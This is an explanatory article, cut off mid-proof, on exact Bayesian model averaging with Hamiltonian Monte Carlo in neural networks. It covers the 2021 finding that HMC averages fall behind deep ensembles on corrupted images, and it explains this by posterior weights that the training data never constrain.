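# Exact Bayesian model averaging in neural networks under covariate shift

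## Bayesian neural networks, model averaging and covariate shift

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Ordinary training searches for a single good setting of the weights, whereas the Bayesian approach averages the predictions of every possible setting, counting each in proportion to how well it fits the training data and how plausible it was beforehand. When networks that fit the data equally well give different answers, the averaged prediction is uncertain.

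That uncertainty matters most when a deployed model receives inputs unlike its training data, as medical classifiers and self-driving cars eventually do. Computing the average exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers relied on approximations for decades. In 2021, researchers found that better approximations were not always more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, contrary to what many had assumed.

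### From prior to model average

Given an input $x$, a network with weights $w$ assigns a probability $p(y \mid x, w)$ to each possible output $y$. In classification, these are the class probabilities. In regression, the network usually outputs the mean of a Gaussian over $y$.

The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over the weights before any data are seen. Usually, each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and a common variance, so $p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2 I)$. For example, the digit classifier in *MPL-HMC* (2026) has 21,210 weights and biases, each with a zero-mean Gaussian prior of variance one.

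The likelihood is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training labels. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $n$ independent examples it is a product, $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior into the posterior, the distribution over weights after training:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'}$$

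The prediction for a new input is the Bayesian model average:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

Bayesian model averaging combines the networks' predictions rather than their weights. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) compare this to an ensemble of uncountably many networks in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. Neither integral has a closed form for a neural network. In practice, one draws $M$ weight settings $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from the posterior, or an approximation to it, and averages their predictions as $\frac{1}{M}\sum_j p(y \mid x, w_j)$.

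### The MAP estimate and weight decay

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the single weight setting with the highest posterior density. The denominator in Bayes' rule does not depend on $w$, so it drops out:

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_w \left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) + \log p(w)\right]$$

With the Gaussian prior, $\log p(w) = -\|w\|^2 / 2\alpha^2$ plus a constant, so maximising the posterior means minimising the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The gradient of the penalty is $w/\alpha^2$, so each gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta/\alpha^2$ and subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient of the training loss. This shrinkage is weight decay, a standard part of network training. It shrinks weights that don't improve the fit towards zero, and a narrower prior makes it stronger.

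Ordinary training with weight decay thus approximates the MAP estimate. It is also a crude form of Bayesian inference, which *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes as replacing the whole posterior with a spike at one point. If the posterior is sharply peaked, this changes the prediction little. But modern networks have so many weights that the data leave the posterior broad, and the prediction averaged over the posterior can then differ a good deal from the prediction at the peak.

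### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws weights from the posterior by simulating a moving particle. Physicists invented it in 1987 to simulate quantum chromodynamics, and Radford Neal introduced it to statistics in the 1990s through his work on neural networks. This account follows *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011).

Picture a frictionless puck sliding over a landscape. Its position is the weight vector $w$, and the height of the ground is the potential energy

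$$U(w) = -\log\left[p(w)\, p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\right]$$

so that weights with high posterior density lie in the valleys. The puck also has a momentum $r$, with one component per weight, and a kinetic energy $K(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|^2$ if its mass is one. The total energy is $H(w, r) = U(w) + K(r)$. One iteration then goes as follows.

1. **Draw a momentum.** Each component of $r$ gets a fresh random value from a standard Gaussian. This is a kick in a random direction.
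2. **Simulate the motion.** A computer cannot follow the puck continuously, so it takes $L$ short "leapfrog" steps of size $\varepsilon$. Each consists of a half step for the momentum, a full step for the position and another half step for the momentum:

$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \varepsilon r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$$

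3. **Accept or reject.** The end point $(w^*, r^*)$ becomes the next sample with probability $\min\left[1, \exp\left(H(w, r) - H(w^*, r^*)\right)\right]$. If the move fails this test, the chain stays where it was and the old weights count once more in the average.

The puck needs fresh momentum because its motion conserves total energy. Without new kicks, it could never climb higher than its starting energy allows, so it would never reach some regions of the posterior. Momentum also carries the puck a long way in a consistent direction, whereas simpler samplers move at random.

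The order of the half steps also matters. For a one-dimensional Gaussian, the true path of position and momentum is a circle. When Neal simulated it with a step size of 0.3, Euler's method, the textbook way to step through a differential equation, spiralled off towards infinity, while the leapfrog path was indistinguishable from the circle. Leapfrog steps also preserve volume in the joint space of positions and momenta, and they are reversible, so flipping the momentum and running the same steps leads back to the starting position. These two properties make the simple acceptance rule valid.

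If the simulation were perfect, $H$ would stay the same and every proposal would be accepted. Finite steps introduce an error, which the third stage corrects. In one of Neal's examples, 25 leapfrog steps on a two-dimensional Gaussian left $H$ 0.41 too high, which gives an acceptance probability of $e^{-0.41} \approx 0.66$.

This correction is why HMC is the reference for "exact" inference. If the current weights are a draw from the posterior, so are the next ones, whatever the step size. Provided the chain can reach every region, its samples converge to the posterior as the run grows longer. The thesis *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family that includes HMC, the gold standard for samples that are exact in this limiting sense.

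Every real run stops short of the limit and yields a finite number of samples, the earliest of which depend on the starting point and are discarded as "burn-in". A deeper problem is that no test can certify convergence. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that the sampler might never find a region holding most of the posterior's mass. Practitioners can only look for signs of failure. To compute a common diagnostic, $\hat{R}$, they start several chains from different points and compare the variation in the pooled samples with the variation inside each chain. A value well above one means the chains are stuck in different places. A value near one is reassuring, though all the chains may have missed the same region. "Exact" inference in neural networks therefore means inference with no built-in bias, run with as much computation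 as was available.

### Cheaper approximations

Each leapfrog step needs a gradient over the entire training set, and one HMC sample from a modern network can take tens of thousands of passes through the data, so most practical work uses methods that need less computation.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks of the same design, each trained from a different random start, whose predicted probabilities are averaged with equal weight. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks and recommended five networks as a default.

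Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that treats all weights as independent. Training adjusts a mean and a spread for each weight to bring this Gaussian as close as possible to the true posterior. This requires twice the usual number of parameters.

Stochastic-gradient sampling also simulates a moving particle, but computes each gradient on a small batch of data. Welling and Teh added random noise to ordinary training steps in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* and showed that the weights converge to posterior samples as the step size shrinks. The batches also add unwanted noise, which *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2014) offsets with a friction term in the momentum update. These methods usually omit the accept-or-reject step, so at any practical step size they sample from a distribution somewhat different from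 the posterior.

### Covariate shift and how to score a prediction

Training and test data come from the same distribution in the standard setting of machine learning. Under covariate shift the inputs change while the relation of label to input does not. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, write this as

$$p_{\text{train}}(x, y) = p_{\text{train}}(x)\, p(y \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(x, y) = p_{\text{test}}(x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

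with $p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x)$. Corruptions are the most common laboratory version. A photograph of a dog with added noise, blur or fog still shows a dog, but no training image looked like it. An input that belongs to none of the known classes, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, poses a different problem: no correct answer is available, and the most one can ask of the model is low confidence.

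Accuracy is the share of inputs whose most probable class under the model is the correct one, so it does not measure the model's confidence. The test log-likelihood does depend on confidence. It is the average of $\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \mathcal{D})$ over the test examples, and higher is better, though many papers report its negative, for which lower is better. It is a "proper" score, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probabilities. Confident mistakes lower it sharply. An example contributes $-0.69$ to the average's sum if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, and $-6.9$ if the probability is 0.001.

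Calibration is a separate matter. Of all the predictions made with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. To measure the gap, one sorts the $N$ test predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_S$ by confidence and computes the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\, \left|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\right|$$

Here $\text{acc}$ is the share of correct predictions in a bin and $\text{conf}$ is the average confidence. The measure is popular and easy to read, but a useless model can score perfectly on it. With ten equally common classes, a model that always assigns 10% to each class has a calibration error of zero.

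### Why researchers expected better inference to help

Wilson and Izmailov reasoned that a modern network has so many weights that it can represent many different functions that all agree with the training data. These functions can differ little near the training data but should disagree more farther away. Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 on a strange image, and another, equally good on the training set, gives it 0.05. Their average is 0.5, which fairly expresses ignorance. Ordinary training would have picked one of the two and reported 95% confidence either way. Wilson and Izmailov attributed the well-known overconfidence of neural networks to this reliance on a single network. They also expected averaging to improve accuracy, since good models that err in different places should cancel some of each other's errors.

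Benchmark results seemed to support this. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods on images, text and advertising data under increasing shift. One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 16 types of corruption at five intensities each. The calibration errors below are the median and upper quartile over all corrupted versions. Temperature scaling rescales a trained network's confidence to match held-out data. Dropout switches off random units at prediction time, which has an approximate Bayesian interpretation.

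| Method on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Median calibration error | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Every method that averages over networks beat the plain single network, and the ensemble held up best under the most damaging corruptions. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the normal test set but made the best predictions when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted.

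The evidence for specifically Bayesian methods was weaker than this suggests. On the corrupted photographs, variational inference was applied to only some of the network's layers and did no better than temperature scaling. Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on the much larger ImageNet collection, and it performed poorly throughout on the advertising data. Deep ensembles performed best overall, but their inventors had presented them as an alternative to Bayesian inference.

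Wilson and Izmailov argued that a deep ensemble can approximate the Bayesian model average better than a variational Gaussian does. The posterior of a neural network has many separate modes, and a variational Gaussian covers only one of them, where the networks behave much alike. An ensemble places one network in each of several modes, so it captures more of the disagreement that matters for the average. They checked this on a small regression problem, using 200 HMC chains as a near-exact reference. The ensemble's predictions were close to the reference, while the variational ones were far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. They then built MultiSWAG, which fits a Gaussian around each of several separately trained networks and averages predictions over all the Gaussians. On heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, it reached a clearly better log-likelihood than deep ensembles, and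 other corruptions showed similar trends.

The more of the posterior a method covered, the better it performed on corrupted images, so exact inference should perform best. But extending the argument from a toy regression to image classifiers was a guess. Almost no one had measured how closely the popular approximations matched the true posterior of a realistic network, so their errors might partly explain their success under shift. The argument from disagreement also supports caution more directly than accuracy. A blurred image of a dog still has a correct label, and averaging helps to find it only if the individual networks remain reasonably accurate on such images.

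The first paper on deep ensembles, by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, already warned that even exact Bayesian model averaging is not guaranteed to be robust under domain shift. It added that the quality of the uncertainty estimates depends on whether the prior is correct as well as on the approximation, and that "priors of convenience" can give unreasonable results. The independent zero-mean Gaussian is one such prior.

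## A residual network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and tested on corrupted photographs

Testing that warning on a realistic image classifier required accurate samples from its posterior, which took so much computation that researchers had relied on approximations instead. In April 2021, Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to draw such samples for a residual network on CIFAR-10. They wanted a reference for how a true Bayesian average behaves, and did not propose HMC as a practical method. On ordinary test photographs, the average was more accurate than a single trained network and slightly more accurate than a deep ensemble. On corrupted photographs, it was much less accurate than the ensemble and no more accurate than the single network.

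### The network and the sampler

The network was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Izmailov and colleagues replaced its batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which handles each image separately. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using averages over a batch of images, so the prediction for one training image depends on the others and the likelihood no longer splits into one factor per image. They also replaced the usual ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, with the smooth function Swish. This made the energy surface smoother, so the sampler accepted a larger share of HMC proposals.

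The training set was a random selection of 40,960 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. That number divides evenly among the 512 tensor processing units, Google's chips for machine learning, that shared the work, so each chip had 80 images. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/5.

The simulated particle has to travel far enough for each sample to differ from the last. If the posterior were a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$ in every direction, position and momentum would trace a circle. After a quarter-turn, the new position would depend only on the random momentum at the start, so successive samples would be independent. A quarter-turn takes a simulated time of $\pi\alpha/2$. Izmailov and colleagues used this length for the real posterior too, on the reasoning that in a large network the prior largely sets the posterior's scale. Their samples bore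 this out: most weights varied about as widely as under the prior. With a step size of $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the number of leapfrog steps per sample is

$$L = \frac{\pi\alpha}{2\varepsilon} = \frac{\pi\sqrt{1/5}}{2 \times 10^{-5}} \approx 70{,}248$$

One sample took roughly an hour. Larger steps would have saved time but reduced accuracy. In a trial of 50 iterations, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% at the chosen step size to 12.5% at a step 50 times as large. Earlier attempts to run HMC on the full training set had generally used no more than 100 leapfrog steps per sample, mostly on small networks and datasets.

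The researchers ran three chains from different random starts. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240, for 720 networks in all. They report using more than 60 million epochs, or passes through the training data, in total. Their list of settings gives 50 million, which fits if the discarded samples are left out. The single network took 500 epochs, and an ensemble of 50 such networks took 25,000.

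### Accuracy on clean and corrupted photographs

The shifted test set was CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Izmailov and colleagues used the same 16 corruptions and five intensities as Ovadia and colleagues. All methods learned from the same clean images. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, with the standard deviation over three runs.

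| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images, average | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64 ± 0.25 | 70.91 ± 0.93 | 18.7 |
| Single trained network | 83.44 ± 1.14 | 71.04 ± 1.80 | 12.4 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.49 ± 0.10 | 76.99 ± 0.39 | 11.5 |

On clean images, HMC was six points ahead of the single network and one point ahead of the ensemble. It also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and in classifying film reviews as positive or negative. On corrupted images, the ensemble was six points ahead of HMC. HMC and the single network tied on average, since the 0.1-point gap between them is far smaller than the variation between runs.

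Many readers know this result from a more dramatic comparison, in which HMC scores 44% and ordinary training 69%. Those figures come from only one of the test's 80 combinations of corruption and intensity, the "pixelate" corruption at its highest intensity, which redraws the photograph in coarse blocks. The overall averages are level, but Izmailov and colleagues report that at high intensities even a single network outperformed the average of 720 HMC samples. HMC must therefore have led on at least some of the milder corruptions, and its advantage shrank and then became a deficit as the images moved further from the training data.

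A tie on corrupted images is a bad result for a method that leads by six points on clean ones. Models that do better on familiar images usually do better on shifted ones too, as Izmailov and colleagues noted in their June 2021 follow-up. The loss to the ensemble is the firmer finding, because the six-point gap is several times the variation between runs. The ensemble also averages over networks, so averaging alone cannot explain the loss.

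In *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) tested ten of the 2021 team's released HMC samples on CIFAR-10. The individual networks had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.800 (lower is better), while the average of their predictions scored 0.381. A typical HMC sample is a rather poor classifier, and the quality of the average depends on the samples' errors cancelling. For some photographs in the April study, one sample gave the correct class a probability near one and another gave it a probability near zero. Izmailov and colleagues suggested that cancellation makes up for these weaknesses on clean images but is not enough when the inputs are noisy.

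### A smaller network and photographs from another collection

In June 2021, a partly different team, again led by Izmailov, repeated the comparison with a much smaller network of two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The team ran one HMC chain of 100 iterations, each with about 5,000 leapfrog steps, and discarded the first ten iterations. This took about two hours on eight graphics processors. The baselines were a single MAP network and an ensemble of ten.

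The smaller experiment removes a mismatch in the larger one. In April, the researchers tuned HMC's prior and the single network's weight decay separately. The resulting weight decay corresponds to a prior variance of 1/10, half the variance HMC used, so the single network was not quite the MAP estimate for the same model. In June, the Gaussian prior and the weight decay both corresponded to a variance of 1/100.

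The Bayesian network was again more accurate than the ensemble on clean images, but at the second-highest corruption intensity it was less accurate than even the single network on most of the 18 corruptions tested, including all four kinds of random noise. A Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian, did not change this. Noise and blur also did the most damage to the ResNet-20, so the weakness does not seem limited to one design or size of network.

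The team also tested the small network on STL-10, a collection of uncorrupted photographs from a different source that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The Bayesian network beat the single network but still lost to the ensemble by a wide margin. Relative to ordinary training, the change of source hurt the Bayesian network less than added noise did, which suggests that the effect depends on the kind of shift.

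Defenders of Bayesian networks might argue that accuracy is the wrong measure, because averaging is meant to make the model suitably unsure about unfamiliar inputs, and a wrong answer given with low confidence does little harm. Log-likelihood and calibration error test this argument.

The results for the small network give the defence some support. Averaged over the corruptions, the Bayesian network had a better log-likelihood and a lower calibration error than the single network. At high intensities, however, it did much worse than the ensemble on both measures. It also did worse than the single network on both measures at the highest intensity of pixelate and of impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values.

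The defence is weaker for the ResNet-20. Its log-likelihood under HMC was poor across the corruptions and, at the highest intensity, slightly worse on average than the single network's. The calibration results were mixed. On clean images, HMC's confidence was slightly below its accuracy, while the single network was overconfident. An underconfident model can become better calibrated on corrupted images because its accuracy drops closer to its confidence, so a low calibration error there does not necessarily mean that its predictions are useful. Log-likelihood also depends on how well the model identifies the correct class, and on this measure HMC's extra caution did not make up for its lost accuracy.

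Izmailov and colleagues raised a further objection to the defence in June. People can often still recognise the corrupted photographs easily, and a good method for estimating uncertainty should not report high uncertainty about an image that is only slightly unusual. Deep ensembles can recognise such images and still report high uncertainty for images very unlike the training data.

### Had the chains converged?

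The three HMC chains might not have converged to the posterior, in which case 70.9% would be the accuracy of a poor approximation and weak evidence about exact inference.

The April team computed the diagnostic $\hat{R}$ for every weight and for every class probability the network predicted on the clean test set. Most weights had values near one, but some had very large values, so the chains were clearly sampling from different distributions in weight space. The values for the class probabilities looked much better, with about 91% below 1.1.

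Disagreement between chains' weights can be harmless. Reordering the hidden units of a layer along with their connections changes the weights but not the network's output, so two chains can sample the same functions with different weights. Sommer and Rügamer argue in *Position* (2026) that weight-space diagnostics are therefore uninformative for neural networks, and that diagnostics based on predictions can mislead too. Here, the 91% refers to clean images, and two chains that make the same predictions on those could still differ on the corrupted images, which the disputed result concerns.

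The researchers also compared each chain's averaged predictions with those of the other two chains, on both kinds of image. They counted how often the most probable class was the same, and they computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images. The last two rows of the table compare the ordinary baselines with HMC in the same way.

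| Compared with HMC | Same class, clean | Same class, corrupted | Distance, clean | Distance, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another HMC chain | 94.0% | 86.0% | 0.074 | 0.133 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 79.3% | 0.115 | 0.220 |
| Single trained network | 85.5% | 72.0% | 0.190 | 0.334 |

Fully converged chains with unlimited samples would make identical predictions. On corrupted images, these chains predicted different classes 14% of the time, which is too often to call the average exact. This may be partly because each chain had a limited number of samples. Still, the chains were more similar to one another than to either baseline, and accuracy on corrupted images varied by only about one percentage point between runs. If poor convergence explains the low accuracy, then three chains with different random starts all missed the same, more robust region of the posterior. No diagnostic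 can rule that out, but nothing in the results suggests it.

Other checks were reassuring, though limited. Performance on clean CIFAR-10 images rose gradually as the team discarded more of the early samples, then levelled off at about 50 iterations, where they set the cutoff. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one long chain, which suggests that a single chain can reach much of the useful variety. On a small regression problem, two independent chains gave almost identical predictions, both between the clusters of data and beyond them.

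Even a chain that has converged needs enough samples for a stable average. In June, Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy for averages of 10 to 1,200 samples, using a fully connected network on MNIST digits, where long runs take less compute. The evidence therefore applies to the photographs only by analogy.

| Test images (MNIST) | 10 samples | 100 samples | 500 samples | 1,200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
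| Clean | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Impulse noise | 85.3% | 90.7% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Motion blur | 81.6% | 82.1% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Change of scale | 67.3% | 69.5% | 69.9% | 70.2% |
| Brightness | 23.7% | 22.3% | 24.1% | 23.4% |
| Stripe | 28.2% | 34.8% | 39.3% | 38.0% |
| Edges only | 58.8% | 63.3% | 64.4% | 64.3% |

Ten samples were enough on clean digits, but results on the stripe corruption kept improving up to 500. A run that looks long enough on familiar data can therefore be too short for shifted data. Beyond 100 samples, though, the gains were only three or four points on the stripe corruption and less than two elsewhere. More samples would not have fixed the brightness result, which stayed below 25% throughout. The small photograph network used 90 samples and the ResNet-20 used 720, so a shortage of samples can explain little of the failure, unless photographs behave very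 differently from digits.

The likely cause gives a further reason to doubt that longer chains would help. According to the main explanation, weights that don't affect the training predictions keep random values from the prior, which disturb the output when the inputs change. These weights are the easiest for HMC to sample, because their posterior is the Gaussian prior itself and the trajectory length was chosen so that each accepted proposal would be an independent draw from that distribution. Imperfect mixing elsewhere in the network would hardly affect them, and a perfect sampler would leave them just as random.

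### What training without augmentation means for the baselines

Practitioners normally train image classifiers on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each photograph, a technique called data augmentation. Neither study used it. Izmailov and colleagues left it out of the April study for two reasons. HMC needs the energy and its gradient to be fixed functions of the weights, but random changes to the images would make both vary from one evaluation to the next. Also, the log-likelihood averaged over random changes does not correspond to a valid likelihood.

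The second problem arises partly because the simple way of adding augmentation undercounts the training data, as Marek, Paige and Izmailov explain in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024). A network may train on many versions of a photograph, but together they count as only one observation. The likelihood is then too weak relative to the prior, and the network underfits. Researchers commonly compensate with a cold posterior, which concentrates the distribution around its best-fitting weights but is no longer the standard Bayesian posterior.

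Leaving out augmentation lowers accuracy considerably. Kim and colleagues tested four standard stochastic-gradient samplers on clean CIFAR-10 images. The samplers misclassified 13% to 16% of the images without augmentation, and 7% to 10% with augmentation and a cold posterior. HMC, run without augmentation in the 2021 study, had an error of 10.4%. Even on clean images, then, a sampler that needs far less computation can be more accurate with augmentation than a near-exact one without it.

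The comparison within the 2021 experiments was fair, since every method faced the same restriction. But HMC's six-point lead was over a single network with 83.4% accuracy on clean images, much weaker than one a practitioner would deploy. The tie on corrupted images probably also overstates HMC's relative performance, because augmentation would likely raise the single network's accuracy on corrupted photographs as well as clean ones, and an ordinary classifier would then outperform HMC on the corrupted ones.

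Augmentation might also help HMC. Izmailov and colleagues expected that more varied training images would narrow the posterior, which should leave fewer weights at random values. How much of the damage this would undo depends on the shift, since crops and mirror images only rearrange the same smooth textures and don't resemble pixel noise. The April paper left augmented HMC to future work, so the 2021 figures compare exact inference with ordinary training without augmentation, a condition that fits the mathematics of HMC better than it fits usual training practice.

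### Larger runs since 2021

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the experiment in 2025 or 2026, or a full HMC run on a larger image classifier. Researchers have mostly treated the 2021 samples as a fixed reference. Kim and colleagues call HMC the "gold standard" and use the released samples to judge their own method. Marek and colleagues describe the 2021 samples as "extremely high-fidelity" but draw their own with an algorithm that needs less computation.

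Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) worked with larger networks in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*. They dropped the accept-or-reject step and explored the neighbourhoods of individual modes. Their sampler goes through the small batches of data in one order and then in reverse, which cancels much of the error from using batches. It gave better calibration than standard training on pictures of clothing, faces and chest X-rays.

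Sommer and Rügamer list recent sampling runs on a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, a vision transformer with 22 million and a convolutional network with 73 million. The first two had a better log-likelihood than a deep ensemble, and the third had a better log-likelihood than an average of weights from a single training run. None of the runs used HMC on the full training set, and the listed scores are for ordinary test images, not corrupted ones.

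This change of method was deliberate. Sommer and Rügamer argue that the accept-or-reject step is a poor use of computation in very large networks. Few proposals pass, so the chain yields few distinct samples, and the error from too few samples outweighs the bias that the step removes. They also note that the 2021 study could run only a few chains. They recommend many parallel chains that start from networks already trained in the ordinary way.

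That recipe may well give better predictions, but it is a weak test of exact inference under shift. Ordinary training leaves the weights that do not affect the fit close to zero, and a short chain that begins there may never move them far. Kim and colleagues found that a standard stochastic-gradient sampler, starting from the same point as the 2021 HMC samples, moved about 61 in weight space between consecutive samples, whereas HMC moved about 323. A sampler that stays so close to its starting point could do well on corrupted photographs because it has kept some of the benefits of ordinary training, regardless of what the exact posterior would predict.

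## Handwritten digits and weights the training data never constrains

Weights that have no effect on the training predictions are easiest to find in a network that reads handwritten digits. Each 28 by 28 pixel MNIST image has a digit near the centre, and many pixels close to the border are black in all 60,000 training images. Izmailov and colleagues began their June 2021 explanation with these "dead" pixels. They then proved more generally that if any linear combination of the inputs stays constant throughout training, a matching combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior distribution, so its value in every posterior sample is a random draw from the prior.

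### Pixels that are always black

The simplest digit classifier in the study is a fully connected network, in which every pixel feeds every neuron of the first hidden layer. It has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Neuron $j$ of the first layer outputs

$$z_j = \phi\left(\sum_{i=1}^{784} x^i w_{ij} + b_j\right)$$

Here $x^i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from that pixel to the neuron, $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, and $\phi$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

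Suppose pixel $k$ is zero in every training image. Then $x^k w_{kj}$ is zero whatever the weight, and the likelihood does not depend on $w_{kj}$. Let $w_{\text{rest}}$ stand for all the other weights. If the prior treats $w_{kj}$ as independent of them, as the usual Gaussian does, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \left[p(\mathcal{D} \mid w_{\text{rest}})\, p(w_{\text{rest}})\right] \times p(w_{kj})$$

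The weight $w_{kj}$ appears only in the last factor, so its posterior equals its prior (Lemma 1 of the study). Collecting more digits does not change this posterior as long as the pixel is black in all of them.

The MAP estimate maximises the same product, so it sets $w_{kj}$ to exactly zero, where the zero-mean Gaussian peaks. HMC instead samples $w_{kj}$ from the whole Gaussian. When a neuron's 784 incoming weights are laid out as an image, the MAP weights form a clear pattern with a blank border, while a posterior sample looks like noise from edge to edge.

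A worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 100 pixels are always black in training, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a corruption adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon_k$ with a standard deviation of 3 to each pixel. Izmailov and colleagues used this prior and this noise in their digit experiments. The 100 pixels change the input to neuron $j$ by $\sum_k w_{kj}\epsilon_k$, which has variance

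$$100 \times 0.1^2 \times 3^2 = 9$$

and so a standard deviation of 3. In the MAP network, these pixels change the input by 0, though noise still enters through the other 684. For comparison, if the pixel values have an average square of one, 784 weights drawn from the same prior give a neuron a total input with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{784 \times 0.01} = 2.8$ on a clean digit. The disturbance from the border alone is about as large as that. Averaging over many samples does not cancel it, because each random shift passes through non-linear activations before the averaging.

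In an extreme case, a single revived pixel can decide the answer. Take a network with one hidden layer, let $u$ be the hidden neurons' inputs from the rest of the image, and let $V$ be the output weights. If the dead pixel takes a positive value $c$, the class scores are $\phi(u + c\,w_k)V$, where $w_k$ holds the pixel's weights to all hidden neurons. ReLU satisfies $\phi(cz) = c\,\phi(z)$ for positive $c$, so

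$$\phi(u + c\,w_k)V = c\,\phi\left(\tfrac{u}{c} + w_k\right)V$$

As $c$ grows, $u/c$ goes to zero and the scores become proportional to $\phi(w_k)V$, so the highest-scoring class depends on the random weights and no longer on the digit. Proposition 1 extends this to deeper networks and shows that the MAP prediction does not depend on $c$. The formal version assumes that the other weights are bounded, which a Gaussian prior does not guarantee, and it concerns very large $c$. It therefore proves that the model average is sensitive to the pixel, but experiments are needed to measure how much a realistic corruption hurts.

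In ordinary training, only weight decay acts on a dead pixel's weight, so without decay the weight keeps its initial value. Izmailov and colleagues found that removing weight decay did little harm overall, because standard initial weights are already small, although decay did help against Gaussian noise. They also trained networks without decay from initial weights drawn uniformly between $-b$ and $b$, with $b$ ranging from 0.001 to 1. Smaller initial weights gave better accuracy on most corruptions. An ordinary network is thus protected because its unused weights are small. If they started out large and random, training without decay would leave the network with much the same weakness as a posterior sample.

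### From black pixels to any linear dependence

Inputs that are always zero are rare in many datasets, and an engineer could just delete them. Linear dependence is harder to remove. Suppose two pixels have the same value as each other in every training image. Their joint contribution to a neuron is

$$x^1 w_1 + x^2 w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x^1 + x^2)(w_1 + w_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x^1 - x^2)(w_1 - w_2)$$

The last term is zero throughout training, so the data constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. MAP makes the weights equal. In a posterior sample their difference is random, and it affects the output whenever noise makes the two pixels differ.

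Proposition 2 covers every dependence of this kind. Suppose all training inputs satisfy $\sum_i c_i x^i = c_0$ for some constants. Appending a 1 to each input turns the bias into one more weight, and the condition becomes $\tilde{c}^\top \tilde{x} = 0$, with $\tilde{x} = (x, 1)$ and $\tilde{c} = (c, -c_0)$ scaled to length one. The proof rotates the axes until this looks like a dead pixel:

1. Choose perpendicular axes of unit length with $\tilde{c}$ as the first, and put them in the columns of a matrix $V$, so that $VV^\top = I$.
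2. Rewrite the first layer as $\tilde{x}^\top W = (\tilde{x}^\top V)(V^\top W)$. Rotated inputs with rotated weights give the same network.
3. The prior $\mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2 I)$ has the same shape in every direction, so the rotated weights are again independent Gaussians with variance $\alpha^2$.
4. The first rotated input is $\tilde{c}^\top \tilde{x}$, which is zero for every training example. Lemma 1 applies to its weights.

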